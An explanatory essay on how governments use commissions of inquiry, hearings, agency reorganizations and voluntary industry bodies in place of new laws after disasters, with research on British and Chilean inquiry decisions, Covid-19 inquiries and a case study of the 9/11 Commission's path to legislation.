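# Commissions, agency reorganizations and voluntary industry bodies as substitutes for legislation

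## What governments and industries do after a disaster instead of passing a law

When an oil rig explodes, a reactor melts down or a large bank fails, people expect their government to make a repeat less likely. The direct way to do that is to impose a duty, by statute or regulation, that a public authority can enforce with penalties. Governments often start instead by appointing a commission, holding hearings, or renaming and reorganizing the agency responsible for the hazard, and sometimes they go no further. The industry may set up its own safety body or publish promises. Each of these is a substitute for legislation if it signals action but places no new legal duty on those who create the risk.

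The term "substitute" refers to a measure's legal effect, not the motive behind it. A minister who orders an inquiry after a rig explosion may be stalling, or may not yet know the cause, in which case a law passed that month would probably be a bad one. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on how industrialized democracies respond to major crises, describes responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" to reorganized institutions and tighter standards. In the first few months, it can be hard to tell which is under way.

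### From disaster to binding rule

In *After Disaster*, Birkland treats earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities after which citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for a solution. According to the *Introduction* to *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and often official commissions then investigate the causes and argue over which rules to change, if any.

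If the United States responds to a disaster with a new law, a member of Congress introduces a bill, and a committee decides whether to take it up, amend it and send it to the full chamber. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. An agency then usually has to write detailed regulations, and inspectors have to enforce them.

Most bills in Congress never get out of committee. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced 16,202 bills, by the combined tallies in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for the first year and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the second. Committees reported at most 1,448 of them, about 9 per cent. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 274 public laws, about 1.7 per cent of the bills introduced.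 That was fewer than the three Congresses before it, which enacted 362, 344 and 442 laws, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024), but even 442 laws would be under 3 per cent of 16,202 bills. Bill counts exaggerate the failure rate somewhat, because leaders often fold the text of small bills into large ones. The 118th Congress did not enact the rail safety bill that senators introduced after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio.

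In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Japan's, the government normally has a majority, so a safety bill that ministers back will usually pass. A proposal is more likely to fail earlier, when ministers decide whether to introduce a bill.

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers given to it by a statute, which is a law passed by the legislature. It binds companies as firmly as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the American procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, answers them, and publishes a final rule that generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's authority, and Congress can overturn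 a rule or refuse to fund its enforcement. An agency can also repeal its own rule by repeating these steps.

After a disaster, an agency whose existing powers are broad enough can impose a new duty without a new statute. People often assume that if Congress passed nothing, nothing binding happened.

Issuing a regulation can be slower than passing a law, although on paper it could take a few months. Between 1981 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, took between 15 months and 19 years to issue a standard, and more than seven years on average, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors. Experts and officials blamed added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding court review.

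A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor law, that the Chemical Safety Board had urged OSHA to write a standard to prevent combustible dust explosions. The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules itself. Two years after that recommendation, OSHA still had not issued a standard when sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killing 14 workers.

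### Commissions of inquiry

A commission of inquiry is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to establish what happened and recommend changes, but it cannot enact them.

In Britain, a minister can set up an inquiry and choose its chair, scope and powers. Congress usually creates its own commissions by statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 created since 1989. Presidents, department heads and agencies can set up others without waiting for Congress.

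Governments can announce an inquiry quickly, but it generally takes much longer to finish. American commissions have had deadlines ranging from under six months to three years or more. British inquiries have no standard deadline, and *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the Institute for Government think tank, shows that they have been getting longer. The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London took seven years, during which the country had five prime ministers. But the Bichard Inquiry of 2004 finished in eight months and led to major changes in background checks for people who work with children.

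Costs vary just as widely. Congressional commissions have cost from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million. The average British inquiry cost £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 and £69.4 million in the decade after. Taxpayers pay for this, and the minister who announced the inquiry has often left office before the report arrives. Lord Faulks, who has been a witness, lawyer and chair in inquiries, told the House of Lords that an inquiry can be "a useful political tool" for putting off an uncomfortable issue (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). Political scientists call it blame avoidance when people choose a response because it shifts or delays the blame they would face.

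A commission's power to compel evidence depends on its legal basis. A statutory inquiry can legally demand testimony and documents. A British inquiry without such powers relies on cooperation, and several, including the Post Office inquiry, had to convert to statutory form partway through. In the United States, each congressional commission gets its powers from the statute that creates it (Straus 2022), so two commissions with similar names may have quite different powers.

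These powers cover only evidence. A British inquiry cannot determine civil or criminal liability. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* quotes a House of Lords committee as saying that once an inquiry reports, "there is no obligation on government to act". The Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after a nurse murdered babies at an English hospital, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries and found that public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or roughly a fifth. The figure doesn't show how many of the other recommendations were worth adopting.

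Legislators can bind themselves in advance. In five rounds of military base closures, a commission's list had force because Congress had already provided by statute that it would take effect after presidential approval unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the whole list.

### Legislative hearings

At a hearing, members of a legislative committee question witnesses, usually in public. The chair can call a hearing within days or weeks, and it costs little beyond staff time. Congressional committees can subpoena people and papers, and a witness who knowingly lies to them commits a crime. But a committee cannot order a company to fit a valve or an agency to issue a rule. It influences them through embarrassment, the threat of a bill and control of budgets.

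Senators held a hearing on OSHA's slow rulemaking in April 2012, on the day the auditors released their report. They heard that a quarter of the agency's standards took ten years or more. EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade-press account, also reports that Senator Michael Enzi used the hearing to ask for more emphasis on voluntary programs. He granted that new or updated standards were a "necessary tool" but pointed out that workplace deaths and injuries were falling steadily anyway.

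### Reorganization by order and by statute

An agency reorganization changes a regulator's name, structure or reporting line. Who makes the change matters more than how the new organization chart looks.

A president, minister or cabinet secretary can reorganize an agency by order under existing law. This can happen very fast, partly because agency management is exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure that new regulations must go through. The US Interior Secretary signed the order breaking up the offshore drilling regulator about a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. The main drawback for the sponsor is disruption, since staff move, offices change names, and for a while people are unsure who does what. An order cannot give the agency powers beyond those in its statute or raise penalties set by statute. A successor who dislikes the new arrangement can usually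 undo it with another order.

A reorganization by statute has to pass every stage of the legislative process, but it allows the legislature to grant new powers and protect the regulator's independence, for instance by limiting a minister's freedom to dismiss its head. Japan used a statute to create its new nuclear regulator after Fukushima, as Britain did to abolish the Financial Services Authority. These reorganizations are not substitutes for legislation, because legislation created them, though they can look like mere changes of name. Whether companies face a new duty depends on what else the statute contains and how the new agency uses it.

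Governments can create the same kind of agency with or without legislation. After a fatal helicopter crash off Newfoundland, the Canadian judge Robert Wells recommended a separate, independent safety regulator for the offshore industry. He wrote that governments could establish it by amending legislation, by regulation, by a memorandum of understanding or by other means, according to the excerpt of his report in Bud's Offshore Energy's *Judge Wells Recommends Separate Offshore Safety Authority for Newfoundland* (2010). A regulator created by memorandum would have been much easier to dissolve than one created by legislation.

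### Industry bodies and commitments

A voluntary industry body is an organization that companies create and fund to set or check their own safety practices. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no authority can enforce directly. A company that breaks such a promise may still be liable for deceiving customers or investors, but it had no legal duty to take the safety measures it promised.

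Companies can make a voluntary pledge or set up an industry body without anyone's permission, though a government may press them to do it or host the announcement. A pledge can be ready in days, while a body with staff, standards and inspectors takes months or years to set up, and its members must fund it with fees and lend it engineers. A pledge costs very little to publish but may be expensive to keep, and outsiders often have no way to check whether companies are keeping it.

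An industry body can compel its members only as far as they have agreed, using contracts, peer pressure or the threat of expulsion. Companies that never joined can ignore it. Some bodies have gained extra leverage, as the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did through insurers. Such a body can put more pressure on companies than a written pledge can, though neither has the force of law.

### Three outcomes

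After any of these responses, safety may improve, the government may adopt a binding rule, or pressure for action may fade without either. A binding rule is the easiest outcome to verify because it leaves a legal record. Safety has improved if there are fewer deaths, spills or collapses for a given amount of activity, so a fall in accidents during a drilling slump is weak evidence of improvement. Pressure has faded when bills expire, hearings stop and nobody in power is still calling for action.

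A single response can have mixed results. A commission can lead an agency to tighten its practice at once and a legislature to pass a law two years later. An industry body can make its members safer but also persuade legislators that no law is necessary, an effect known as forestalling. Companies outside the body then carry on as before. A rule does not guarantee safety if the agency lacks inspectors. Assessments of a response can also change with time, because a campaign that seems to have failed may revive after a second disaster.

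### Why it is hard to tell what worked

Major accidents are rare, so a period without one is weak evidence that an industry has become safer. If a hazard causes a major accident once in 25 years on average, and accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the expected number in ten years is 10/25, or 0.4. An industry that changed nothing would then have a probability of e to the power of −0.4, about 67 per cent, of going ten years without a major accident.

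If a reform halved the risk, to one accident in 50 years, the chance of ten quiet years would rise from 67 to about 82 per cent. A quiet decade is therefore only weak evidence that the reform worked. A new accident wouldn't show that it had failed either, since even the improved industry has an 18 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Under the old risk, the chance of an unbroken quiet spell falls below 5 per cent only after about 75 years.

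Investigators get around this partly by counting close calls, events that could have caused harm but did not. If an industry has 20 a year, a drop to 10 would be hard to attribute to luck. But the count depends on people reporting them. A good new safety program may raise the count because workers start to speak up, and a bad one may lower it.

Safety and policy also improve for reasons unconnected with the response, such as better equipment, cheaper sensors and stricter insurers. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries' policies for reducing disaster risk before and after 2011. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those that had suffered unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and other natural hazards progressed no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less.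 Someone studying a single country that improved its policy after a terrible flood might have wrongly credited the flood. The governments scored themselves, and natural hazards, unlike industrial accidents, leave no company to blame, so the result may not apply to oil rigs, but a study of a single industrial accident can still make the same mistake.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the substitute, and comparing disasters that led to laws with disasters that led to commissions doesn't reveal it, because the two groups differ from the start. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists factors that separate significant from cosmetic change, including the severity of the harm, how close to home it feels, whether it is one of a series, and whether officials already had a reform waiting that had been blocked. Several of these factors would push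 companies to be more careful whatever the government did.

Any comparison with a law also has to account for how long the law would actually take. Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. OSHA took seven years and nine months on average, according to the witness who testified to the Senate HELP Committee. At that pace, if OSHA had begun a dust standard on the day the investigators asked for it, the standard would still have been nearly six years away when the sugar refinery exploded.

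## Why governments appoint commissions of inquiry

Governments appoint commissions of inquiry even though a commission may end up criticizing them. Political scientists have three main explanations. The government may want to delay a decision, deflect blame, or find out what went wrong so that it doesn't happen again. Most ministers probably have more than one of these motives, but the explanations lead to different predictions about how governments behave, and researchers have tested some of these predictions.

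### Delay, blame avoidance and learning

A government may appoint an inquiry to delay action, which the British call kicking the ball into the long grass. If delay is the motive, we would expect the government to announce the inquiry within days of a disaster, while the newspapers are full of it, and to be most eager to do so when an election is close. It would care little who sits on the inquiry as long as the procedure is slow. The report would arrive after the election, or once the responsible ministers have moved to other jobs.

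Blame avoidance predicts that ministers will be more selective, agreeing to an inquiry when the fault seems to lie with a company, a local council or an earlier government, and resisting when it may lie with them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, collects the ways scholars think an appointment could protect a minister. Appointing an inquiry suggests that the minister shares the public's concern and so is not a suspect. It may also block rival investigations, since legal conventions limit what Parliament and the press can do while an official inquiry is sitting. If the report clears the government, the verdict should carry more weight from a judge than from a politician, an effect scholars call "borrowed authority". So the minister should choose a chair with a reputation for independence, and hope that a favorable report comes early and a critical one late.

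The official reason for appointing an inquiry is to learn from what went wrong. According to the Institute for Government, the British government regards "preventing recurrence" as the main purpose of a public inquiry. A government with that aim would appoint an inquiry when the cause of a failure was unclear and the lessons might apply elsewhere, regardless of who was at fault. It would want members who understood the technology or service that failed, and it would want findings soon enough to use them, in interim reports if necessary.

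Serving or retired judges chaired about two thirds of the notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005. Ministers may have wanted to borrow a judge's authority, but they may equally have wanted an investigator without party ties, the reason a commission under Lord Salmon gave in 1966 for recommending senior judges. Who picks the members may reveal more about a government's motives. The Israel Democracy Institute's *State Commissions of Inquiry* explains that a proposal for a politically appointed commission on the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 broke with Israel's accepted model of an independent state commission.

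### British decisions from 1984 to 2003

Researchers can't tell why ministers agreed to inquiries without also studying the cases in which they refused. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) identified 620 issues that did not lead to an inquiry during two decades under Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair, and compared a random sample of them with the issues that did. Inquiries followed 6.6 per cent of all the issues, or about 44.

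Medical researchers use the same design for rare diseases. They collect the rare cases, sample the common ones, and correct the estimates for the true proportions. Sulitzeanu-Kenan used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the government appointed an inquiry. Coders rated how close the blame came to the government, and grouped private individuals, companies and local authorities at the "remote" end of the scale. He measured media salience, or how prominent an issue was in the press, by counting articles in national broadsheets. The model also included the government's popularity, who was prime minister, the timing of elections, and whether the government had already refused an inquiry into the same issue.

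He found that short-term blame avoidance, media salience and government popularity strongly influenced the decision. The effect of popularity conflicts with the view that inquiries are purely about learning, since a disaster has the same lessons whatever the government's poll ratings. Media salience is harder to interpret, because a very bad accident attracts more coverage but may also offer more lessons.

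Ministers appointed inquiries into fewer than one in ten of the 620 issues, which is evidence against the simplest version of the delay argument. If an inquiry were an easy way to bury an issue, ministers would be unlikely to pass it up so often. However, many of the issues were presumably too minor to justify an inquiry, so the refusal rate for real disasters may be much lower.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan had tested delay directly in an earlier study, *Scything the grass* (2007). He followed press coverage of 40 British events for eight weeks each. Ministers had appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them. He found the other 22 by searching broadsheets for events where someone had called for an inquiry but ministers had not appointed one. Ministers announced eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event, and the average wait was under four days. Nobody can know much about the cause of a disaster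 after one day, though an investigation is arguably most useful then.

News coverage fell steeply both for events that led to inquiries and for the comparison events, and it fell no faster after an inquiry. Inquiries had seemed to make a difference in a preliminary analysis. But events that lead to inquiries start with more coverage, so they have further to fall, and the effect disappeared once Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose comparison events that had also begun with heavy coverage. He suspects that political commentators make the same mistake when they say that an inquiry ended coverage of an event.

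The matching was imperfect, since the inquiry group still began with an average of 56 articles, against 36 in the comparison group. That gap should have exaggerated any effect of inquiries, which makes the null result a bit more convincing. The eight-week period is a bigger limitation, because a minister who wants to get past an election two years away doesn't need coverage to fade that soon.

### How the public reacts to an inquiry

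Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2006 paper reports two experiments on whether an inquiry changes whom people blame. The participants, 474 British adults, read a made-up news story in July 2004 about a drug that the health department had approved and then been slow to withdraw. Sulitzeanu-Kenan based the story on Opren, an arthritis drug linked to 83 deaths, but changed the name so that readers would not remember how the real case ended.

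In the first experiment, half the readers also learned that the minister had appointed a public inquiry under a senior judge. This made no significant difference to how responsible they held the minister (p = 0.95). Both groups blamed the drug safety agency most (8.05 on a ten-point scale), followed by the department (7.11) and the minister (6.05). The story placed most of the failure in the agency, so readers may simply have understood it correctly. But having an agency to blame seems to give a minister some protection even without an inquiry, which may be part of the appeal of reorganizing an agency.

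In the second experiment, readers saw a verdict on the affair. It either cleared the department or criticized it, and it came either from the judge's inquiry or from a politician. The same words had about the same effect on blame whoever spoke them, so borrowed authority did not show up. What did change was how credible people found the judge:

| Who gave the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticized the department |
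|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician | 3.85 | 3.77 |

*Average credibility on a ten-point scale. The minister gave the favorable speech and the leader of the opposition the critical one.*

An inquiry that cleared the government was barely more credible than the minister defending himself. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility". He points to Lord Hutton's inquiry into the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. Commentators praised Hutton's independence during the hearings, when they expected a critical report, and turned on him when the report was largely favorable to the government. Hutton later agreed before a parliamentary committee that his image had gone from "fearless forensic investigator" to "establishment lackey".

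The sample was not representative of Britain, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan reweighted it by sex and voting intention and got the same results. He also used only one story, and readers thought the critical verdict fitted it better. They might have believed a favorable report if the government in the story had plainly behaved well.

These results make it harder to see what ministers gain. Ministers may be wrong about the benefits, or the experiment may have missed the relevant comparison. It compared appointing an inquiry with saying nothing, but a minister under pressure has to choose between appointing one and publicly refusing, which may look like a cover-up. As the New Statesman (2025) puts it, "No one ever lost an election by announcing an enquiry." On the second explanation, an inquiry only ends the dispute about whether to hold one, without making the public any less angry about the disaster.

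### Chile

In *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, Carla Cisternas examined how Chilean governments used expert commissions between 1990 and 2022. She built a list of commissions from archives and measured critical events using a very large database of news reports. Governments appointed more commissions when the president was unpopular and when critical events were frequent, but fewer when events were severe or prolonged.

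Her explanation is that experts with official authority may say something damaging, and in a severe crisis that risk outweighs the benefit of handing them the problem. The pattern would also arise if presidents in a severe crisis had to act at once and had no time for a commission. Either way, the finding suggests that governments don't automatically appoint a commission when they are in trouble, and that they may be least likely to do so when there is most to investigate.

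Chile's expert commissions are a broader category than the British inquiries in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's studies, because those studies excluded bodies that only advise on future policy. An unpopular president might appoint experts on pensions or schools for reasons largely unrelated to a disaster.

### Covid-19 inquiries in 78 countries

Government responses to disasters are hard to compare because disasters differ so much. Covid-19 came close to a natural experiment, because nearly every government faced the same disease at roughly the same time. *How many democratic countries have conducted COVID-19 public inquiries?* (Bardosh, Lacour and colleagues, 2025) looked for national inquiries in 78 countries that met a minimum standard of electoral democracy. By the end of 2024, only 25 of them, about a third, had held one.

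Those 25 countries held 32 inquiries, but parliamentary committees ran 15 of them. Opposition parties can often start a committee investigation, so its existence is weak evidence that the government wanted one. Only 14 of the 32 were public inquiries in the usual sense, so at most 18 per cent of the governments had set one up. Canada has a strong tradition of public inquiries but had held no national one on Covid-19.

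Richer and more democratic countries were more likely to investigate, as were countries where official bodies routinely hold the executive to account. Countries that concentrate power in a president were less likely to do so. This fits the view that governments appoint inquiries when they have to. Kira Pronin, who co-wrote the study, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Covid-19 Public Enquiries around the World* that many governments were reluctant at first and gave in only under considerable pressure. She adds that governments that acted voluntarily often seemed to do so in good faith, "at least on the surface".

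The evidence for good faith comes mostly from the terms of reference, which set out what an inquiry must examine. About 78 per cent of the inquiries had a broad mandate covering the whole pandemic response. Of the 32 mandates, 22 mentioned harm that the government's own measures might have caused, most often economic harm, which a government trying to protect itself could have left out. But few mandates explicitly required a judgment on whether the response had been adequate, and a broad mandate can also lead to a long report with no sharp conclusions.

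Nine of the 14 public inquiries began in 2020 or 2021, while governments could still use the results. I would consider this timing better evidence if the numbers were not so small.

The Scandinavian countries were the first to appoint commissions on the Covid-19 pandemic, because they use commissions routinely after a crisis. Sweden appointed its commission in June 2020. In its first report, the commission strongly criticized the government for failing to protect the elderly, and some policies changed as a result.

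Fourteen public inquiries into the Covid-19 pandemic lasted 16.7 months on average. Britain's, under Baroness Hallett, is by far the longest and is projected to take five and a half years, ending in late 2026. Other democracies have finished theirs much faster, so the length of an inquiry is at least partly a choice.

### More inquiries, and older grievances

British governments launched 69 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, up from 19 in the previous 30 years, according to Institute for Government research cited by the Inner Temple Library (2023). Eliot Wilson's opinion column *Labour is weaponising public inquiries* puts the number under way or agreed at a record 25.

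Many recent inquiries differ from those that ministers announced within days of an event in the 1980s and 1990s. The Institute for Government (2025) describes the recent ones as a last resort. The inquiries into infected blood, the Post Office scandal and the violence at Orgreave during the 1984 miners' strike came after long campaigns and several earlier investigations that had failed to settle the matter. A wish to delay can't explain why a government would reopen a dispute that its predecessors had managed to ignore.

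Blame avoidance might lead a government to appoint an inquiry if the blame would fall on someone else. Wilson accuses the Labour government of welcoming inquiries that embarrass its opponents and resisting those that might implicate its own ministers. He is a critic of that government, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan also excluded inquiries into a rival party's time in office from his 2006 and 2007 studies because he thought ministers appoint them to claim credit. The coalition government's banking commission of 2010, which followed a crash under Labour, may be one such inquiry, though it also led to legislation.

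### Why recommendations stay on the shelf

A government can shelve a report even if it meant to act when it appointed the inquiry, so the low adoption rate that the Thirlwall Inquiry found does not prove that ministers never meant to act.

Part of the problem is how inquiries are designed. Pronin notes that their members usually come from outside government, which makes them more independent but leaves them without the contacts or tools to get anything adopted. A broad remit tends to produce vague advice, while a narrow one produces advice that officials can use but may miss something important. Norway's Covid-19 commission carefully documented harms to groups ranging from sailors stuck on their ships to schoolchildren whose mental health suffered, but in Pronin's view its recommendations were broad and came with no plan for implementing them.

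Inquiries also have to both assign blame and draw lessons. A digest of Matthew Flinders's work in The Political Quarterly says scholars long saw these roles as largely incompatible, and links this to the complaint that reports end up "left on the shelf". An official who may lose her job over her testimony has good reason to say as little as possible, even about what would have prevented an accident.

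Inquiries can also last for years. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) lists the statutory inquiries then in progress, including one on child abuse in Scotland that dated from December 2014 and one on undercover policing that dated from March 2015. After a decade, the officials who must carry out the advice may never have met the people who asked for it, and the service under investigation may work differently.

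Even a recommendation that becomes law may never take effect. Lord Justice Leveson reported on the British press in 2012, after journalists had hacked people's phones. Parliament passed Section 40, a provision meant to push newspapers into joining an approved regulator by exposing those that stayed out to extra legal costs. Street and colleagues recount that ministers never brought it into force and that the Media Act 2024 repealed it. In that year's election, only the Greens promised to carry out Leveson's proposals.

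### Proposals for tracking what governments do

In Britain, survivors and bereaved families do most of the work of pressing the government to act after an inquiry. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the New Statesman that "it shouldn't all be down to them". They have to keep journalists interested for years, and groups with fewer members or less appealing stories will find that harder. In the United States, members of the 9/11 Commission did some of this work themselves by continuing to lobby after they had reported.

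The Institute for Government and campaigners have called for a National Oversight Mechanism, a public body that would follow up inquiries' recommendations. A Nuffield Foundation paper of July 2026 proposes a Council of Inquiries that would review how the government implements them and report to Parliament. Either body would make it harder for a minister to welcome a report and then not act on it, but the pressure would still be political because the recommendations would not be binding.

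The main objection is that a government can be right to reject a recommendation. An inquiry studies one disaster in detail, and its members may not have to weigh the cost of their advice against other uses of the money. Hospitals that adopted every recommendation from every inquiry could end up with overlapping checks that take nurses away from patients. A rule designed to prevent a repeat of one accident may also do little to prevent other kinds.

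A monitoring body that only counted adopted recommendations would make this worse. Vague recommendations are the easiest to mark as done, since a department can satisfy a call to "strengthen cooperation" by holding a meeting. Commissioners who wanted a good score would have reason to ask for small changes. It would be better to require the government to say, by a fixed date, which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others, and then have the monitoring body check whether the accepted ones changed anything. A minister could reject a recommendation, but would have to do so publicly while people still remembered the disaster.

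## The 9/11 Commission and the laws that followed

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, is the standard example of a commission of inquiry that led to legislation. President George W. Bush had not wanted the commission. Its ten members investigated how 19 al-Qaeda hijackers managed to kill nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. Congress enacted their best-known proposal less than five months after they reported, and several others in 2007.

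### From White House resistance to a statute

The Bush administration argued that a broad inquiry was unnecessary, might expose classified information and could hamper the war on terror, according to Washington Monthly. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman and Representative Tim Roemer introduced legislation to create a commission anyway, but most of their colleagues were reluctant to support it because the president was so popular.

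On June 11, 2002, the victims' families held a rally at the Capitol that drew heavy press coverage and won a handful of Republicans over to the idea of an independent commission. Meanwhile, the House and Senate intelligence committees were running a joint inquiry, and its hearings revealed new details of what the agencies had missed. The Senate then voted 90 to 8 for an independent commission, according to *Commission Timeline*, an online chronology.

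In October negotiators announced a deal, but it soon collapsed. The White House said the remaining disputes were over how many commissioners' votes a subpoena would need and who would appoint the chairman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Accuse Bush of 9/11 Deceit*, lawmakers replied that the real issue was whether the White House wanted a commission at all.

Congress settled both points in Title VI of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*. No more than five of the ten members could belong to the same party, and none could hold a government job. The president chose the chairman, and Democratic leaders chose the vice chairman. A subpoena required the agreement of those two or the votes of six members, so neither party could issue one alone. The commissioners later subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City for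 records.

When Bush signed the act on November 27, 2002, he named former secretary of state Henry Kissinger chairman, according to the White House's *President Signs 911 Commission Bill* (2002). Kissinger withdrew within weeks because he did not want to disclose his consulting firm's clients. Bush replaced him with Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey. Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, became vice chairman.

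### The report and the 2004 act

The commissioners published a unanimous report on July 22, 2004, and it became a national best seller. The report did not blame Bush or his predecessor, Bill Clinton, for the missteps that contributed to the attacks, according to American City & County's *More F's Than A's*. That probably made it easier for the commission's five Republicans and five Democrats to sign it.

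The best known of the commission's 41 recommendations was to create a director of national intelligence. At the time, the head of the CIA was also supposed to coordinate more than a dozen other intelligence agencies, but he controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget. The secretary of defense controlled the rest. The commissioners wanted a separate director with authority over the agencies' money and staff, and a National Counterterrorism Center where analysts from different agencies would work together.

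Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed these changes at first, as the political scientist Jordan Tama recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). John Kerry, Bush's opponent in the presidential race, endorsed the recommendations at once. Less than two weeks after the report came out, Bush said he would support a national intelligence director.

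The Pentagon continued to oppose the proposal. In *Spying Blind* (2007), a book on why American intelligence agencies failed to adapt to terrorism, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld attacked it in private meetings with members of Congress. In October, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to the head of the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had to keep control of its intelligence agencies' budgets to ensure that the agencies supported troops in the field. On November 20, the Speaker of the House pulled the bill from the floor.

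Negotiators then weakened the new director's authority over budgets and personnel. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 8, and Bush signed it nine days later.

### Why Congress acted in 2004

The idea of a national intelligence director was more than 30 years old. The congressional joint inquiry had recommended creating one in December 2002, only 15 months after the attacks, but Congress had not acted.

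Zegart counts that as the last of four chances for intelligence reform that Bush and Congress missed after the attacks. In the first weeks, the intelligence committees decided to investigate before they legislated, and Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the FBI's legal powers without changing how the bureau worked. In November 2001 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, proposed moving three large agencies out of the Pentagon, but Rumsfeld's opposition blocked the plan. In June 2002 Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security but left the main intelligence agencies out of it. The attacks were therefore not enough to produce intelligence reform, even when officials had a plan.

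One change by 2004 was that the investigators making the recommendation agreed with each other. Members of the joint inquiry had split along party lines over blame, and some had written harsh dissents. On the commission, Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator, said that he and others chose not to write minority opinions because the members had come to respect each other. But more than two thirds of the national security commissions that Tama studied also reported unanimously, and few of those had a comparable effect.

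The timing also helped, because the report came out during a close presidential race. George Tenet, the CIA director and the agencies' most prominent defender, had just resigned. That same month, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a scathing report on the prewar claims about Iraq's weapons, so candidates across the country had to answer questions about bad intelligence. Both chambers passed versions of the bill in October, but the final vote came five weeks after the election, when members had much less to fear from voters. The campaign therefore can't fully explain why the bill survived after nearly collapsing in November.

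The families and commissioners kept pressing for reform through the fall. Between July 22 and December 10, they received more national television news coverage than the war in Iraq. Zegart calls them the first interest groups for intelligence reform in American history, and several officials told her they were crucial. By contrast, Harold Brown, who had led a commission on the intelligence agencies in the 1990s, admitted to Tama that its members "didn't make a big push."

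Having a simple request helped them. Reporters could easily find out whether a member of Congress supported a national intelligence director. William Webster, a former head of both the CIA and the FBI, thought another commission had failed because it lacked "one big recommendation to get people's attention." Tama found no clear evidence that commissions with shorter lists of recommendations do better. However, journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's proposals, so it helps to choose which ones to push.

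### The report card and the 2007 act

The commission closed on August 21, 2004. Its members then set up a private organization, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, and lobbied for their recommendations with a tiny staff in a Washington office, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006). The project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (December 2005) graded the government on each of the 41 recommendations.

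| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | Curbing terrorist financing |
| B | 12 | National intelligence director; National Counterterrorism Center |
| C | 9 | The FBI's national security workforce; screening passengers for explosives |
| D | 12 | Information sharing; protection of critical infrastructure; congressional oversight of intelligence |
| F | 5 | Radio spectrum for emergency services; security grants based on risk; checking airline passengers against watch lists; publishing the intelligence budget; common standards for detaining suspects |
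| Incomplete | 2 | A strategy against terrorist travel; the CIA director's new role |

*B and C include plus and minus grades.*

Jamie Gorelick, one of the Democratic commissioners, said "No parent would be happy with this report card," EHS Today reported. The commissioners were grading progress on their own proposals, which they naturally favored. But the letter grades gave reporters an easy story 17 months after the original report and showed who had failed to act. Members of the commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill later copied the method.

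The project shut down at the end of 2005 with most of the agenda unfinished. In the 2006 elections, Democrats promised to enact the remaining recommendations, and they won control of both chambers. The House took up the bill first in the new session, and Bush signed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act in August 2007.

By then, Congress had legislated on three of the five subjects that had received an F. A 2006 law set a date for television stations to hand over radio spectrum to emergency services. The 2007 act tied more of the security grants to risk, though each state kept a guaranteed minimum. It also required the government to publish an intelligence budget figure. The report card gave the new majority a list to work from, but the change of majority probably mattered more, because the previous Congress had had the same list for a year.

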